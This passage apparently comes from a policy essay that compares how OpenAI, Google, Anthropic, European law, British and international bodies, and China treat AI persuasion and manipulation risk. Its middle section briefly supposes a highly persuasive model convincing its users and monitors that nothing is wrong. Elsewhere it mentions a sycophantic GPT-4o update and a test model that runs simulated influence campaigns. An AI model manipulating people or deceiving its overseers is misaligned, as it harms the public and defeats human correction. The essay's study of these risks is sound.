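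Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported a mixed reaction. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian countries. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might demote risks just as their models approached them. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the change, arguing that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation and that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. An online analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also judged that removing persuasion "seems right", but expressed some worry about models' ability to manipulate and deceive.

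Later experiments gave both sides some support. Bogen's worry looks better founded now that AI has out-persuaded world-champion debaters. But most of the AI's effect faded within months, and campaigns can already achieve much of that effect with small, free models. OpenAI's decision seems defensible for the models tested so far.

OpenAI's decision not to keep a persuasion threshold is harder to defend for much more persuasive models. A model that could convince almost anyone of anything might also convince its users, and the people who monitor it, that nothing was wrong. The harm would then be irremediable in practice, because the people who had to fix it would no longer want to. Banning accounts would not help much. Keeping a threshold that no model has yet reached would require little from OpenAI beyond the tests it already had.

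Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. Outsiders can't easily test this. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, while it strengthened its defences, it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. So it will delay training to deal with a danger it tracks. But it did this after a security incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face, so the decision is weak evidence about its motives in 2025.

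OpenAI does not appear to have reversed the decision. The framework ratings in its July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. The changes OpenAI announced in August concern monitoring, alignment and security.

### Google's threshold

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, keeps the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The changes must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect them to cause severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI.

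Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release, with an alert level set slightly below the threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, Google must develop safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it and verifying who they are. It must also write a safety case, and an internal body must accept the remaining risk before the public gets the model. Google recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, the same level of security it recommends for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

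This is a real release condition, but a narrow one. Google puts manipulation under misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors", so the condition would not cover an assistant that gradually made its users less able to judge claims if nobody was using it to attack them. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for weapons and misalignment, covering harm that is significant but less than severe, but it did not introduce one for manipulation. Google calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory", so it may change a lot.

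When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can also consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. If OpenAI released a highly manipulative model and relied only on usage rules to restrain customers, Google would have a reason to relax its own safeguards.

Google and OpenAI disagree less about the facts than their decisions suggest. Google acknowledges that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than some other harms, and that society can defend itself. For these reasons, it avoids very expensive security but still requires a review before release. OpenAI treats similar considerations as reasons not to have a threshold. Google's approach shows that a company can track a slower harm without imposing the same security costs as it would for a pandemic virus. But nobody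 has yet seen how the threshold would work under pressure, and Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

### Training without a threshold

Anthropic decided against a threshold for persuasion in the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but thought the ability was too poorly understood for a commitment. It has since tested whether a model can run an influence operation on simulated social media against moderators and opponents, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one scenario, the model tries to use a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. The tested version had less training to refuse harmful requests, so that the results would reflect its abilities and not its safeguards.

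Anthropic addresses the wider effects of AI on reasoning in its constitution for Claude, a document about the model's character and values published in January 2026. It wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, to avoid exploiting people's psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic accepts some dependence on AI, since people sensibly rely on doctors and encyclopedias they cannot check, but only if the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it weren't.

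In its constitution, Anthropic looks beyond individual users and describes a harm subtler than physical destruction, in which AI weakens the structures that support public discussion, collective decisions and self-government. Examples include the loss of people's ability to think for themselves and extreme concentrations of power. Anthropic also observes that copies of Claude share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes add up, as in the jury example.

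On political subjects, Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral language, represent different views fairly and generally keep its opinions on divisive questions to itself. It also wants Claude to avoid false balance by stating well-supported empirical conclusions plainly, even if some people dislike them.

Anthropic uses the constitution to write and grade training examples. If a user asks how to vote on a plan for new housing, for instance, the examples might favour a response that explains the main considerations and asks what the user cares about over one that simply names a side. Such training affects millions of conversations and can make the model somewhat better without a precise definition of good enough. A release condition, by contrast, requires somebody to decide before launch whether the model passes. Anthropic could therefore train Claude to protect public discussion even if nobody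 could measure damage to that discussion well enough to justify delaying a product.

The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic has kept its word. They can test some of the behaviour the constitution covers, such as even-handedness, but not all of it. Training is also imperfect. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort users' beliefs in some Claude conversations from the month before Anthropic published the constitution.

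Anthropic's few absolute prohibitions are much closer to the usual focus of AI safety than to harms to collective reasoning. Among other things, they forbid helping to make weapons capable of causing mass casualties, attacking critical infrastructure and producing child sexual abuse material. They also forbid helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, which could involve destroying a democracy. But none specifically covers manipulating voters or reducing the variety of public debate. Anthropic leaves those cases to the model's judgment and other values, and to more general rules against deception.

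### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to society as a whole. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that offers companies a way to comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

Companies that follow the EU code's safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code's definition of manipulation covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament feared a draft would make testing for disinformation and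 harm to democracy voluntary. The final code requires companies to assess the risk of manipulation, but not every threat to democracy.

A signatory must set criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable, and may release a model only if the risk meets them. On paper, even OpenAI can therefore release a model only if its risk of manipulation is acceptable under those criteria. The law also lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, so it has more force than a voluntary policy.

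OpenAI has accepted such a condition but left much unsettled. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and mentions influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns that undermine democratic processes. The framework describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but has only one paragraph on manipulation and no tiers for it.

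OpenAI says it is at an early stage in assessing manipulation, and it does not yet estimate the probability or severity of manipulation as it does for the other three risks. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is reasonable for influence operations, because investigators can see patterns across accounts that would not appear in a test of one model. But without a tier for manipulation, outsiders cannot tell what result would make OpenAI delay a release. In the new document, OpenAI has returned manipulation to its list of risks but has not restored anything like the threshold it removed in 2025.

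The code leaves some room for diffuse harm. Besides the four compulsory risks, companies have to look for others, and the code mentions possible effects on democratic processes and freedom of information. A developer that found its assistant was narrowing political debate across a country could treat this as a further systemic risk, but it would first have to investigate the effect and decide that it was serious enough. OpenAI's and Google's 2026 frameworks each list four areas of risk, and in each, only manipulation directly concerns what people believe.

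The Digital Services Act, an older European law, deals with diffuse harm more directly. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess how their services, including their design, affect public debate and elections. A platform could have to assess the effects of its recommendation system even if nobody had tried to manipulate its users. The law could also apply to a chatbot's search function if the function had at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union and the Commission designated it. Because the law regulates services already in use, it imposes a continuing duty rather than a condition for releasing a new model.

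California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also addresses, draws a narrower line. It covers catastrophic risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It counts only deaths, serious injuries and damage from a single incident, so a slow decline in public reasoning would not qualify, even if its total effects were much greater.

### What governments study

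In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team in the institute to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute can test companies' models but cannot block their release, so the announcement changed its research priorities, and perhaps the government's idea of the field, but not the conditions for releasing a model.

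The institute continued its research on persuasion after it was renamed. Its researchers led the largest of the persuasion experiments, which *Science* published later that year. This could count as security research, since a hostile government might use a persuasive chatbot. But institute researchers also studied ordinary use, where the findings matter even if no hostile government is involved. They estimated that about 13% of eligible British voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election, and tested whether such use left people better or worse informed.

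The work is compatible with the promise to stay out of arguments about free speech. The researchers measured how much people's opinions changed and whether factual claims were accurate, without deciding which opinions people should hold or which posts a platform should remove. A narrow official remit can leave room for research on public reasoning, but a later director or minister could easily decide that such work falls outside it.

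The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is broader in scope, partly because it is meant to summarise evidence rather than regulate. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It classifies influence and manipulation as malicious use. The report found that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs in experiments, but that its real-world use for manipulation was not yet widespread.

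The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, which don't require anyone to act maliciously. It covers people who trust an AI system's mistakes, lose skills by relying on it or become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. In one study it cites, the rate at which doctors found growths during colonoscopies without AI fell by about six percentage points after their clinics introduced the technology. The report therefore recognises some damage to reasoning as an AI risk, which affects what counts as AI safety research. But most of this evidence is about individuals, and it doesn't establish whether a profession or an electorate becomes worse at correcting its errors when all its members use similar assistants.

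### Does the law or policy need a culprit?

Two example problems help to compare these decisions. In the first, a political campaign uses a model to deceive voters. In the second, a popular assistant answers accurately but gives millions of people the same few arguments, and nobody intends harm.

| Policy or report | What it can affect | Campaign that deceives voters | Assistant that narrows debate |
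|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Releases | Left to usage rules and monitoring | No provision |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Releases | Included, but with no capability tiers | Not among the listed risks |
| Google's safety framework | Releases | Included if the model reaches the severe threshold | Outside its definition of misuse |
| Anthropic's constitution | Training | Included | Included |
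| European code of practice | Releases | Included if it poses a systemic risk | Possible if the developer identifies a systemic risk |
| British institute's work | Research | Included | Some related research |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Idea of the field | Included | Mostly effects on individuals |

Institutions tend to recognise manipulation more readily than diffuse harm. The important difference is whether a company can accuse somebody of manipulation, not whether the target is an individual or a group, since the European code expressly covers attempts to manipulate whole populations. Policies that can stop a release usually apply only when there is such a person to accuse, while training principles and research programmes can address damage that nobody intended.

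OpenAI made a partial exception after an update made GPT-4o too flattering, a case that involved no manipulator. It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. But OpenAI was mainly worried about what flattery did to individual users, so the promise might not cover an assistant that people liked and whose only harm was to make public debate less varied.

Poor measurement explains only part of the pattern. Google set a threshold for manipulation while admitting that the research was at an early stage, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion after developing several tests. The available remedies may matter as much as measurement. A company can suspend a campaign's account, but if the problem is how its assistant answers everyone, it has to change the assistant. Training is therefore a natural place to deal with diffuse harm, which may be why Anthropic's constitution covers more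 of it than any model-release framework does.

China is a much bigger exception. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, whether or not anyone has been found using the service for manipulation. Under technical guidance issued in 2024, providers should test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers should be acceptable. Effects on the public can therefore become a condition of release. But the rules also require models to uphold "core socialist values", so a model may fail for giving citizens accurate information that the government wants to suppress.
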